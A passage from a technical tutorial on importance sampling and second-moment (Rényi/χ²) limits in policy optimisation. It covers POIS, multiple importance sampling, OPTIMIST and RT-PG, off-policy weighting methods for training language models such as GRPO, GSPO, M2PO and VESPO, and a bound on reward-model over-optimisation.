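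Both bounds use truncated weights and a Rényi divergence of order between 1 and 2. Truncation is essential because the algorithm searches over policies. Metelli and colleagues note that if an algorithm simply turned POIS's penalty into a bonus, the optimiser would move towards policies with infinite divergence.

To cover every policy and every episode, Daoudi and colleagues replace the usual ln(1/δ) with

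ln(π²K²/(6δ)) + d ln(1 + dK²),

where K is the number of episodes, d is the number of policy parameters and π is the ordinary circle constant. The first term divides δ among the episodes. The second covers a grid with about 1 + dK² points along each parameter axis. For 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the total is 178 with ten parameters and about 20,700 with 1,000 parameters, compared with 3.0 for one policy fixed in advance. At order 2, the number of trajectories needed for a given margin grows in the same proportion, so covering the whole class costs a factor of about 60 for ten parameters and 6,900 for 1,000.

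Daoudi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the condition holds after every episode, and that the return lost by falling back on the baseline grows only logarithmically with K. The proof assumes that the divergence between any policy in the class and any mixture of earlier ones stays below a finite constant. As we saw for Gaussian policies, this constant can be extremely large over a long horizon. *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* (Azize and Gaizi, 2021) describes an earlier version of the approach. That version's total loss compared with always running the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes.

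The condition applies to the running total, so it is weaker than a guarantee for each policy. With J_b = 1 and η = 0.1, an agent that has run the baseline for 100 episodes could run a policy with an expected return of 0 for the next 11 episodes without violating the condition. That might be acceptable for an online shop but probably not for a hospital.

### How POIS performed

Metelli and colleagues compared three versions of POIS with TRPO and PPO on five simulated control tasks. The policies were simple, with a mean action that was a linear function of the state. Each algorithm had 50,000 trajectories per run and 20 runs per task. The table gives the results and the values of δ that worked best for each version:

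| Task | POIS against TRPO and PPO | δ, hyperpolicies | δ, ordinary policies | δ, per-decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | All versions better | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.99 |
| Inverted double pendulum | Hyperpolicies learned fastest, ordinary policies about equal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Acrobot | Hyperpolicies better, the other two got stuck | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Mountain car | Similar, with hyperpolicies the fastest version | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
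| Inverted pendulum | All versions worse | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9999 |

In 2018, Metelli and colleagues said their method lost to TRPO and PPO on inverted pendulum because it used a single weight for each trajectory. It therefore could not credit good actions in a bad trajectory, whereas TRPO and PPO weight each action separately. They suggested per-decision weights as a possible remedy. They tried these in 2020, but the per-decision version also lost to TRPO and PPO, and it did worse than the original on inverted pendulum, so their explanation is incomplete at best.

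The comparison may also slightly favor POIS. The 2018 paper chose the best δ for each task using five of the 20 runs it then reported. It tried ten values of δ for hyperpolicies but only four step sizes for TRPO and PPO, although it also tuned the step sizes on the same runs.

For neural networks with three hidden layers, Metelli and colleagues added their own results to a published benchmark from 2016. Each entry is the average over five runs, with a 95% confidence interval:

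| Algorithm | Cart-pole | Mountain car | Double inverted pendulum | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 4,694 ± 14 | −67.1 ± 1.0 | 4,117 ± 65 | 92.3 ± 0.1 |
| TRPO | 4,870 ± 38 | −61.7 ± 0.9 | 4,412 ± 50 | 96.0 ± 0.2 |
| POIS, ordinary policies | 4,843 ± 13 | −63.7 ± 0.5 | 4,232 ± 190 | 88.7 ± 0.6 |
| POIS, per-decision | 4,819 ± 59 | −61.0 ± 0.5 | 4,334 ± 115 | 88.2 ± 1.5 |
| POIS, hyperpolicies | 4,428 ± 139 | −78.9 ± 2.5 | 3,161 ± 959 | 76.8 ± 1.6 |

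The first two versions of POIS came close to TRPO on three tasks but did worse on swimmer, where even REINFORCE beat them. The hyperpolicy version had been the best of the three with linear policies, but it was now the worst on every task. This is what we would expect, since d_2 grows with the number of parameters.

On cart-pole, Metelli and colleagues varied δ from 0.2 to 1 for ordinary policies and found that 0.4 worked best. At 0.2, the effective sample size stayed high, but the policy changed too slowly to reach the best performance. Near 1, the weights became very uneven and performance was also worse. At δ = 1 there is no penalty, and the optimised "bound" reached values that no policy could achieve.

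The nominal confidence is 1 − δ, so it is 60% at δ = 0.4, 1% at the tuned value of 0.99, and 0.01% at 0.9999. None of the 15 values in the table above gives a nominal confidence over 90%. In the objective, the factor √((1−δ)/δ) falls from 4.4 at δ = 0.05 to 1.2 at 0.4, 0.1 at 0.99 and 0.01 at 0.9999. For neural networks with ordinary policies, the researchers tried only 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and 0.99 was best on all four tasks. In experiments with one trajectory per batch, however, some tuned values were as low as 0.0001.

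Both papers describe δ as a confidence level, but in these experiments it served as a tuning parameter. In the slides for their 2018 conference talk, Metelli and colleagues call λ a "regularization hyperparameter", which describes its role better.

Other choices further weakened the link to the bound. The 2018 experiments replaced the largest possible reward with the largest observed so far, which makes the penalty too small whenever larger rewards exist. The hyperpolicy version used the self-normalised estimator, for which the researchers' own bound has a margin at least four times as wide at the same δ. The penalty was still useful, since removing it hurt performance on cart-pole. But because of these choices, good learning curves are not evidence that the safety guarantee works.

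### Later alternatives to the full trajectory weight

Some later work avoids maximising an estimate based on full trajectory weights. *Policy Optimization Through Approximate Importance Sampling* (Tomczak, Kim and colleagues, 2019) treats the plain importance sampling objective as unsuitable for optimisation because its variance can grow exponentially with the horizon.

Tomczak and colleagues propose an alternative between importance sampling and TRPO's surrogate objective. Both estimate the gain from a new policy by weighting the advantage at each step. Importance sampling multiplies the action ratios for all steps up to that point, while TRPO uses only the latest ratio. The alternative raises each ratio to a power between 0 and 1. Setting every power to 1 gives importance sampling, while setting the last to 1 and the rest to 0 gives TRPO's objective. They report better results than leading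 on-policy methods on simulated control tasks, and less sensitivity to poorly chosen settings.

Raising every ratio to the power 1/2 changes the trajectory weight from w to √w. The second moment of √w is the mean of w, which is 1 however far apart the policies are, but the estimate becomes biased. For Gaussian policies with a shift of 0.5 at each of 100 steps, the average weight falls from 1 to 0.04, so the estimate ignores most of the gain from late steps. An optimiser can also push individual ratios to extreme values. Tomczak and colleagues therefore still limit how far the policy can move, using PPO's clipping rule instead of a Rényi divergence.

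## Learning from the trajectories of several past policies

POIS discards each batch of trajectories once it has moved on to a new policy. After 50 updates with 20 trajectories each, an agent has collected 1,000 trajectories but learns from only the latest 20. The older ones are still informative if some of the policies that generated them resemble the next policy. Multiple importance sampling combines all the trajectories in a single estimate.

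### Pooling the data

Suppose K past policies, with trajectory distributions Q_1, …, Q_K, produced N_1, …, N_K trajectories, or N in total. The simplest approach is to give each trajectory its usual weight, P(τ)/Q_k(τ), where Q_k is the distribution of the policy that produced it, and average the results. The estimate is unbiased, but a single unsuitable policy can ruin it by adding a few enormous weights.

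The balance heuristic, which Veach and Guibas introduced in 1995 for rendering computer images, avoids this. It treats all N trajectories as draws from the mixture of the past policies,

Φ(τ) = Σ_k (N_k/N) Q_k(τ),

and gives each trajectory the weight

**w(τ) = P(τ)/Φ(τ)**.

The average of weight times return is still unbiased if the policies were fixed in advance. Its mean is Σ_k (N_k/N) Σ_τ Q_k(τ) w(τ) R(τ), which equals Σ_τ Φ(τ) w(τ) R(τ), and Φ cancels with the denominator of w. As before, the environment's probabilities cancel within w because they are the same in P and in every Q_k.

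In the two-action example, suppose one past policy picked B with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.5, and each supplied 500 samples. The target policy picks B with probability 0.9. With separate weights, a B has a weight of 9 if it came from the first policy and 1.8 if it came from the second. The mixture picks B with probability 0.3, so under the balance heuristic a B from either policy has a weight of 3.

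Veach and Guibas proved that no other way of dividing the weight among the policies has much lower variance. If the target policy is one of the past policies, Φ is at least N_k/N times P, so no weight can exceed N/N_k.

The drawback is the amount of computation. Each weight requires the trajectory's probability under all K policies, so Metelli and colleagues estimate that N trajectories require about NK evaluations instead of N. For 1,000 trajectories from 50 policies, that is about 50,000 evaluations. The agent also has to store every past policy.

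### How much the pool is worth

The variance bound for a single behaviour policy carries over with Φ in place of Q:

Var ≤ ‖f‖²∞ d_2(P‖Φ)/N.

(The data contain a fixed number of trajectories from each policy, rather than random draws from the mixture, but this can only reduce the variance.) The divergence from a mixture has no closed form, even when all the distributions are Gaussian. Papini, Metelli and colleagues (2019), in *Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling*, bound it by the harmonic mean of the separate divergences:

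d_2(P‖Φ) ≤ 1 / Σ_k [(N_k/N) / d_2(P‖Q_k)].

The bound is easier to read in terms of effective sample sizes:

**N/d_2(P‖Φ) ≥ Σ_k N_k/d_2(P‖Q_k)**.

The pool is worth at least as much as the sum of its parts.

A short proof for order 2 starts from any positive numbers c_k that add up to 1. Because the function 1/x is convex,

1/Φ(τ) ≤ Σ_k c_k² / [(N_k/N) Q_k(τ)].

Multiplying both sides by P(τ)² and summing over trajectories gives

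d_2(P‖Φ) ≤ Σ_k c_k² d_2(P‖Q_k) · N/N_k.

The right side is smallest when c_k is proportional to N_k/d_2(P‖Q_k), and substituting that choice gives the harmonic mean of the divergences. Choosing c_k = N_k/N instead gives their arithmetic mean, which is a valid but weaker bound.

The harmonic and arithmetic means of the divergences can differ greatly. Suppose each of two past policies supplied 500 trajectories, and d_2 is 2 for the first and 50 for the second. The harmonic-mean bound gives an effective sample size of at least 250 + 10 = 260. The arithmetic mean is 26, which gives an effective sample size of only 1,000/26, or about 38, much less than the 250 from the first policy's data alone. The lower figure is correct for the simple approach with separate weights, because the mean of its squared weights is exactly the arithmetic mean of the divergences.

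If d_2 for the second policy is infinite, the arithmetic-mean bound is useless, but the harmonic-mean bound still guarantees an effective sample size of 250. This guarantee holds despite the second policy because Φ is always at least half of Q_1, so a pooled weight is never more than twice P/Q_1.

In the two-action example, the bound gives 62 + 305 = 367, very close to the true value of 368. But it is much too pessimistic when the past policies complement each other. If one policy picks A 99% of the time, another picks B 99% of the time and the target policy picks each half the time, d_2 is 25.3 for each past policy and the bound gives 40 out of 1,000 samples. The mixture of the two past policies is identical to the target policy, so all 1,000 samples actually count in full.

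### A memory of 10 or 50 policies

Metelli and colleagues added a memory to POIS by replacing d_2/N in the penalty with 1/Σ_k [N_k/d_2(P‖Q_k)]. To see how much the memory helps, they cut the batch size to a single trajectory. The agent searched over hyperpolicies for simple linear controllers and remembered only the latest hyperpolicy, the latest 10 or the latest 50. A fourth version had no memory but collected 10 fresh trajectories per batch. (With a memory, they self-normalised over all the trajectories at once. Normalising each batch separately would have set every weight to 1.)

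| Task | One trajectory, no memory | Effect of a memory |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Failed | 10 policies were enough for the best performance |
| Inverted double pendulum | Failed | 10 helped, 50 helped more, and 10 fresh trajectories beat a memory of 10 |
| Acrobot | Failed | Similar to the double pendulum, but less clear |
| Mountain car | Worked | Little difference |
| Inverted pendulum | Failed | 10 beat both 50 and the batch of 10 fresh trajectories |

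Metelli and colleagues suggest that the last result may have occurred because a noisier estimate made the agent explore more, or because the objective becomes harder to optimise as the memory grows. They also tuned δ separately for each version, so the versions differed in more than their memory.

### The divergence as a bonus

POIS's penalty makes the agent less likely to try unfamiliar policies, even though some may be excellent. Papini and colleagues' algorithm, OPTIMIST, therefore adds the margin to the estimated return instead of subtracting it. Suppose two policies both have an estimated return of 0.5, with margins of 0.1 and 0.4. POIS scores the first higher (0.4 against 0.1), while OPTIMIST scores the second higher (0.9 against 0.6) and runs it.

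OPTIMIST treats the choice of a policy as a bandit problem with one option per policy. Standard bandit algorithms learn about an option only by trying it, but importance weights let every episode inform the estimates for all policies. Before episode t, OPTIMIST picks the policy with the highest value of

(clipped estimate) + ‖f‖∞ (√2 + 4/3) √(d_2(P‖Φ_t) ln(1/δ_t)/t),

where Φ_t is the mixture of all the policies it has run so far.

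The weights need clipping because the upper bounds have to hold in every episode. This requires δ_t to shrink like 1/t², so that the failure probabilities have a finite sum. The margin from Cantelli's inequality is proportional to √(d_2/(δ_t t)), which would then grow like √t. The bonus would get larger with more data, and the agent would never settle on a good policy. With clipped weights, the margin depends on ln(1/δ_t) and shrinks almost as fast as 1/√t.

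Clipping does not limit the bonus itself, which still grows with d_2. Papini and colleagues therefore assume that d_2 between any policy in the class and any mixture of past ones is at most some constant v. Under that assumption, they bound the regret, which is the total return the agent loses by not running the best policy from the start. For M policies and n episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret grows no faster than

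√(n v (2 ln n + ln(π²M/(3δ)))).

The average loss per episode therefore tends to zero, and the number of policies enters only through its logarithm.

The constant v can make the bound uninformative in practice. In the paper's first experiment, the hyperpolicies had means between −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The means of the two most extreme hyperpolicies are more than 13 standard deviations apart, so d_2 between them is about 10^77. The bound falls below the largest possible regret only after more than 10^77 episodes.

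OPTIMIST still worked much better than its bound suggests. In that experiment, a simple control problem with 100 candidate hyperpolicies, it had much lower regret than UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that treats the options as unrelated. A method that models the return as a smooth function of the parameters did even better. In River Swim, an agent must swim against the current to reach a large reward, while staying on the near bank gives a small one. An ordinary gradient method learned to collect only the small reward, but OPTIMIST found the large one. On mountain car, which needs less exploration, OPTIMIST learned a good policy quickly, but POIS and the gradient method overtook it.

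With continuous parameters, finding the policy with the highest bonus is hard. Papini and colleagues search a grid that becomes finer over time. For d parameters, they can keep the computing time for episode t proportional to t², but the regret after n episodes then grows like n^(1−1/d). Halving the average regret per episode therefore takes about 2^d times as many episodes, or roughly 1,000 times as many for ten parameters.

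### When each policy depends on earlier data

The balance heuristic is unbiased if all the policies are fixed before any data is collected. In a learning algorithm, however, each new policy depends on earlier trajectories. In *Reusing Historical Trajectories in Natural Policy Gradient via Importance Sampling*, Lin, Wang and Zhou (2024) point out that most earlier work ignored this dependence and treated the reweighted gradients as unbiased.

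A small example shows the effect. Suppose A and B both pay 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so every policy has an expected return of 0.5. The first policy picks them equally often and runs once. If its action paid off, the second policy picks the same action with probability 0.9, and if not, it picks the other one with probability 0.9. The second policy also runs once. We then pool the two samples to estimate a return:

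| Policy to evaluate | Separate weights, average estimate | Balance heuristic, average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The second policy | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| A fixed policy that picks A and B equally often | 0.50 | 0.38 |

All four numbers should be 0.50. The first row is too high because the second policy favors whatever happened to yield high returns in the first sample. This is the same problem as maximizing a lower bound and testing it on the same data. Fresh trajectories would remove this bias, but pooling them with the old ones brings part of it back.

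The second row shows cross-time bias, Montenegro and colleagues' term for a bias specific to the balance heuristic. The mixture Φ contains the second policy, which depends on the first sample. If the first action received a high reward, the second policy makes that action more common in the mixture, which lowers its weight. Separate weights avoid this because each one involves only the policy that produced the sample and the policy being evaluated.

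Lin and colleagues proved that the first kind of bias disappears in the long run if the algorithm takes steps that shrink towards zero and reuses a fixed number of past batches. After many updates, all the policies in memory are almost identical, so their data are nearly as good as fresh data. The algorithm then converges to the same solutions as it would without reuse.

Their formula for the remaining random error shows a more limited benefit than one might expect. The algorithm follows the natural gradient, so it estimates both the gradient g and the Fisher matrix F from samples. With batches of size B and data from K batches, the variance of the error is proportional to

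S_1/B + S_2/(KB).

S_1 comes from noise in the gradient, and S_2 from the additional effect of noise in the estimate of F⁻¹. Reusing samples reduces only S_2. S_1 doesn't change because each sample influences K updates but has only 1/K of the influence on each. An ordinary gradient method has no F to estimate, so S_2 is zero and the formula predicts no long-run gain from reuse.

Reuse can still help before that limit. Lin and colleagues tested it with a constant step size, four trajectories per update and 50 repetitions. On cart-pole and inverted pendulum, both the ordinary and the natural gradient methods learned faster and more smoothly when they used data from 10 batches. On cart-pole, increasing the number of batches to 50 and then 100 sped up learning further but took more computing time. Reusing data from up to five batches also improved PPO.

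### A faster convergence rate

Montenegro and colleagues studied how many trajectories a policy gradient method needs in total. Their algorithm, RT-PG, pools the trajectories of the last K policies and gives each trajectory its separate weight w. To keep the weights bounded, it replaces w with the harmonic-mean weight w/(1 − λ + λw) from the section on performance guarantees. Weighting each trajectory separately avoids cross-time bias. It also saves memory, because the algorithm needs only the probability each trajectory had when the agent collected it, not the old policies.

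The current policy still depends on the old trajectories. To deal with this, Montenegro and colleagues prove an error bound that holds at once for all the policies the algorithm could have reached. The error of the gradient estimate is then at most proportional to

√(D (d + ln(1/δ)) / (NK)),

where N is the number of fresh trajectories per update, d the number of policy parameters and D the assumed limit on d_2 between any two policies (so the χ² divergence is at most D − 1). Without reuse, K would be 1.

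The aim is to find a policy at which the squared length of the gradient is at most ε on average. The number of trajectories needed grows as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Method | Trajectories | Increase if ε is 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| No reuse, such as REINFORCE | ε^−2 | 10,000 times |
| Best earlier methods, which reuse gradients | ε^−1.5 | 1,000 times |
| RT-PG with a fixed memory of K policies | ε^−2/K | 10,000 times |
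| RT-PG with all past policies | ε^−1 | 100 times |

The last rate, RT-PG's, is the best known for policy gradient methods. It holds from any starting point, with a constant step size and a memory that keeps growing. It doesn't conflict with the result of Lin and colleagues, because theirs describes the final approach to an optimum with shrinking steps and a fixed memory.

However, RT-PG's trajectory count contains the factor Dd, which the on-policy rate does not. With d = 1,000 parameters and D = 2.7, this factor is 2,700, and D can grow exponentially with the horizon. The advantage may therefore appear only when ε is very small. The factor also makes the result compatible with a known lower bound of ε^−1.5, whose proof uses problems where d grows in proportion to 1/ε. The theorem concerns only the gradient, so it does not guarantee a minimum level of performance for any policy along the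 way.

In place of D, the experiments use a separate estimate of the χ² divergence between the current policy and each past one. Both λ and each past policy's share of the combined estimate are proportional to 1/√(χ² + 1), which is 1/√d_2. A policy with a d_2 of 50 gets a fifth of the share of one with a d_2 of 2. The proof does not cover this version, because the shares now depend on the data. Over long horizons, a χ² estimate that is much too low would also give a distant policy too large a share.

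On cart-pole, Montenegro and colleagues compared RT-PG with GPOMDP, a version of REINFORCE that weights rewards per decision. Both used the same number of trajectories for each gradient, but RT-PG collected only 1/K of them afresh. The table shows how many times more trajectories GPOMDP had to collect to match RT-PG's performance, averaged over ten runs:

| Policies in memory, K | 32 trajectories per gradient | 64 | 128 |
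|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |

These ratios would equal K if old trajectories were as useful as fresh ones, so reuse lost little here. With K = 8, RT-PG took 2.4 to 4 times as long to process a given number of collected trajectories, but it needed so many fewer that it should still reach a given performance sooner.

On Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot controlled by a neural network policy, RT-PG outperformed most other methods, including simple pooling with separate weights and the earlier methods with the best theoretical results. The balance heuristic did about as well as RT-PG, so its cross-time bias seems to have mattered little on this task. The heuristic's main disadvantage was the memory needed to store the past policies.

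## Second-moment limits in training language models

Developers of large language models also have to decide how far to trust old trajectories. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and a trajectory is a complete response, often thousands of tokens long. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

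Generating responses is often the slow part of training. Runs by coding agents, for example, can take over 100 minutes (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026, *Prosperity Before Collapse*). Many systems therefore use some machines to generate responses while others update the model. Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues (2026), in *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)*, put the resulting speedup at two to three times. The behaviour policy is then an older copy of the model, and a response's staleness is the number of updates since that copy. Even fresh responses can be slightly off-policy, because the machines that generate text may use lower numerical precision than those that train the model, and so compute a different probability for the same token (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026, *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*).

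### Whole-response weights and token weights

The importance weight W of a response is the product of its token ratios, so its second moment, d_2, can grow exponentially with length. If D_2 is 0.01 at every token, a typical ratio differs from 1 by only about 10%, but over 4,000 tokens d_2 is e^40, or about 2 × 10^17.

The usual training algorithms avoid this product. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt and computes each one's advantage by comparing its score with the group's average. It weights each token by its own ratio alone. Like PPO, it also clips, so a token stops affecting the update once its ratio has moved outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction that its advantage favors.

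Token weights have low variance but are biased. Suppose a response has two tokens, each A or B, and scores 1 only if both are B. As in our running example, the old model picks B with probability 0.1 and the new one with probability 0.9. The new model's true average score is 0.81. The old model writes two Bs 1% of the time, and multiplying by the full weight of 81 gives the correct 0.81. Multiplying by a single token's ratio of 9 instead gives 0.09, which would be the average score if the new model chose one token and the old model chose the other.

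Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) gives the whole response one weight, W^(1/T), the geometric mean of its T token ratios. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that this normalisation reduces variance and lets one clipping range suit responses of all lengths. In the two-token example, the geometric mean is also 9, so the estimate is again 0.09.

The error in GSPO's weights grows with response length. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *VESPO* that GSPO gives two responses of different lengths the same weight if their average log-ratios are equal. If that average is 0.01, the true weight is 2.7 for a 100-token response and about 22,000 for a 1,000-token response, but GSPO gives both a weight of 1.01. *ReSPO* (2026) describes the effect as a target that moves back towards the behaviour policy as responses get longer. The second moment of GSPO's weight, W^(1/T),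 doesn't reveal this error because it never exceeds 1 for responses of two or more tokens, however far apart the models are.

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes multiplying the ratios only up to the current token, and presents this as unbiased with less variance than the full weight. This resembles per-decision weighting, and it is unbiased if we know each token's advantage under the new model. But if the only score comes at the end, leaving out the later ratios means each token is evaluated as if the old model finished the response.

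### Limits on token ratios

Zheng and colleagues' second-moment trust policy optimisation (M2PO) limits the mean of (ln ρ)², where ρ is a token's ratio, rather than the mean of ρ², as the name suggests. Among the tokens that GRPO's rule could clip, M2PO removes those with the largest (ln ρ)² one at a time until the mean for the rest is at most 0.04.

An experiment without clipping motivated the second-moment limit. Training on stale data at first did better than GRPO, and sometimes as well as training on fresh data, but later collapsed. The old responses therefore contained useful information that clipping discarded. Across 90 million training tokens, the importance ratios furthest from 1 tended to occur where the model was most uncertain about what to write next. Frequently clipped tokens included "First", "Thus" and "verify", which often begin a step of reasoning.

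Zheng and colleagues trained six models on mathematics problems, using responses at least 256 updates old. The table shows the average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, stale data | M2PO, stale data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.2 | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
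| Qwen3-8B | 53.6 | 46.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |

On the largest model, M2PO removed 0.06% of tokens, while GRPO clipped 1.22%. For every method, the researchers reported the checkpoint that did best on these same benchmarks, so the scores are somewhat optimistic, especially for runs that peaked and then declined.

A limit of 0.04 per token only weakly constrains whole responses. For small changes, the mean squared log-ratio is close to D_2, so a 4,000-token response with every token at the limit would have a d_2 of about e^160, or 3 × 10^69.

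*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) limits the mean of (ρ − 1)², which directly estimates the χ² divergence per token. Instead of removing tokens, it subtracts a penalty whose strength adjusts during training. The mean squared log-ratio is much less sensitive than this estimate to the large ratios that dominate the variance. For a ratio of 10, the squared log-ratio is 5.3 and (ρ − 1)² is 81, while for a ratio of 0.1 they are 5.3 and 0.81.

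Fakoor and colleagues calculate the effective sample size of the token ratios in a batch and divide it by the number of tokens to get a fraction e. Their algorithm, P3O, caps each token's weight at e and adds a KL penalty with strength 1 − e. When all ratios are 1, e is 1 and the update equals GRPO's. As the ratios spread out, the cap falls and the penalty grows, so the user doesn't need to choose a clipping range.

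The results were mixed, and each configuration ran only once. When an 8-billion-parameter model trained on responses generated at low precision, GRPO and P3O both peaked at a reward of about 0.55. GRPO then fell below 0.1, while P3O stayed above 0.49 up to step 35. In tests with different levels of sampling randomness, P3O avoided a collapse in one setting, but both methods collapsed in another. In a comparison of clipping ranges, P3O came close to the best GRPO run in training reward, but every trained model scored below the untrained one when the answer limit was longer than in training.

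### Limits on whole responses

In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the effective sample size of the whole-response weights fell sharply before training collapsed. Their algorithm, VCPO, multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the ratio between this effective sample size and its value on fresh data. If the ratio falls to a quarter, the learning rate halves. VCPO also truncates weights at 8 and subtracts the baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient.

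With models of up to 7 billion parameters, VCPO matched training on fresh responses in less time:

| Task | Accuracy, fresh | Accuracy, VCPO | GPU hours, fresh | GPU hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| MATH-500 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

The responses were up to 10 updates old on the first two tasks and up to two updates old on the third. In a separate test, training remained stable with responses up to 128 updates old. If a batch contains no heavily weighted response, the two models can seem closer than they are, as with sampled estimates of d_2.

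TETPO, an algorithm by Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues, enforces a minimum effective sample size. It raises all the weights for a prompt to a common power α between 0 and 1, choosing the largest α for which the effective sample size is at least 85% of the number of responses. Suppose seven of eight responses have a weight of 1 and the eighth has a weight of 100. The rule gives α = 0.20, which reduces the outlier to 2.5. If the outlier's weight were a million, α would be 0.07 and the result would again be 2.5. The drawback is that the weights then correct towards a blend of the old and new models, and at a small α this blend is almost the old model.

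A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with TETPO on responses up to 32 updates old averaged 44.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.3% for M2PO and 34.2% for GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 18.5% with TETPO, 15.6% with M2PO and 12.6% with GRPO. M2PO's performance peaked early and then declined in these runs, although it had been stable on much older data in its own paper, possibly because the responses here varied in age.

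These experiments also violated the support condition. The sampler kept only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, while the new model gives the others some probability, so D_2(P‖Q) is infinite. The recorded probabilities did not account for this restriction. TETPO's limit still holds for the resulting approximate weights, but its theorem about the blended target does not apply to them.

Shen and colleagues' VESPO replaces W with W^a · exp(b(1 − W)), where a and b are 2 and 3 for responses with a positive advantage and 3 and 2 for the others. The formula comes from an optimisation problem that limits the average of W under the distribution that the new weights correct towards. This average would be d_2 if that distribution were the new model's. No response gets a weight above 1.25. But a response with a positive advantage and W = 10 gets a weight of about 2 × 10^−10, so VESPO gives almost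 no weight to the responses that exact importance sampling would weight most heavily.

It still worked well in practice. On a 30-billion-parameter model, Shen and colleagues split large batches into up to 64 successive updates, so the last ones used the stalest data. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was:

| Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | VESPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.0 | 59.9 | 70.0 |
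| 16 | 51.1 | 58.3 | 67.3 |
| 64 | 48.6 | 47.6 | 61.8 |

VESPO had only a slight advantage on smaller models, and on one of them it tied with another method. Training collapsed after about 350 steps when VESPO included length normalisation.

### Replaying old responses

The methods described so far normally use each response once. Ma and colleagues store up to 50,000 trajectories and reuse them, adding two extra rounds of training for each new batch. A trajectory's priority is the size of its reward times exp(−age/τ). At their default τ of 500 gradient steps, the priority halves about every 350 steps.

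The decay is a heuristic rather than a limit on d_2. It assumes that the KL divergence grows in proportion to age, and a small KL divergence does not guarantee a large effective sample size.

In the experiments, replay improved results only when combined with decay. On a search task, the best success rate was 51% without replay, 34% with replay but no decay, and 74% with both. On a box-pushing puzzle, the corresponding scores were 0.49, −0.91 and 2.30. With τ = 1,500, the puzzle result was as bad as with no decay, so a user has to tune τ for each task. Replay also gave the model more updates per new trajectory, so the gains are in data efficiency rather than computing time.

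### What the limits prove

None of these methods comes with a lower bound on the new model's expected reward. Their theorems, where they have any, concern the weights:

| Method | What it controls | Level | What its theory bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2PO | Mean squared log-ratio | Token | χ² per token, if every ratio lies between 1/R and R |
| P3O | Effective sample size, through a cap and a penalty | Token | No bound on reward |
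| VCPO | Learning rate, through effective sample size | Response | No bound on reward |
| TETPO | Effective sample size | Response | Variance of the normalised weights, at most 0.18 |
| VESPO | Reshaped weights | Response | Their second moment |
| Replay with decay | Age | Response | No bound on reward |

Bounding reshaped weights makes the updates less erratic, but the weighted average no longer estimates the new model's reward. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) cites an analysis in which a GRPO update improves the objective if the behaviour policy stays close to the current one. This condition concerns progress during training and does not test a finished model.

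It is often easy to test a new language model directly. If the model answers 1,000 fresh mathematics problems, then by Hoeffding's inequality its true accuracy is at most 3.9 percentage points below its measured accuracy, with 95% confidence. This test needs no importance weights and harms nobody.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

A second use of d_2 concerns errors in the reward. When no program can check a response, developers often train a reward model to predict human judgments. Optimization then favors responses that the reward model overrates.

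Let e(y) be the reward model's score for response y minus the true reward. Let Q be the distribution of responses on which developers measured its accuracy, and P the new model's distribution. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the mean of a product is at most the product of the root mean squares, so

E_P[e] = E_Q[w e] ≤ √(E_Q[w²]) · √(E_Q[e²])

= **√(d_2(P‖Q) · E_Q[e²])**.

The reward model's average error under the new policy is therefore at most √d_2 times its root mean squared error under the old one. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues use the same step to bound the difference between their blended target and the new model. The inequality involves no sampling error or δ, but it requires the mean squared error under Q, which developers can only estimate.

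A small KL divergence does not give the same protection. In our earlier rare-action example, a response has probability 0.000001 under the old model and 0.01 under the new one, so the KL divergence is 0.08 and d_2 is 101. Suppose the reward model overrates this response by 100 and is otherwise exact. Its root mean squared error is 0.1 under the old model, but its average error is 1 under the new one, almost exactly the bound. A KL limit is still useful if no error can exceed a modest B, because Pinsker's inequality then limits the increase in the average error to B√(2KL).

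The two penalties also lead an optimiser to different policies. If we subtract β times the KL divergence from the expected score r, the best policy has weights proportional to exp(r/β). If we subtract β/2 times the χ² divergence, the best weights are

w = max(0, (r − c)/β),

where c makes the average weight 1. The weight now grows linearly with the score. For small changes the two penalties are equal. But suppose β is 1, ordinary responses score 0, and one in 10,000 of the old model's responses has a flaw that earns it a score of 10. With the KL penalty, the best policy produces the flaw 69% of the time, and with the χ² penalty, 0.11%. Doubling β reduces the KL figure to 1.5%, although it also holds back real improvements.

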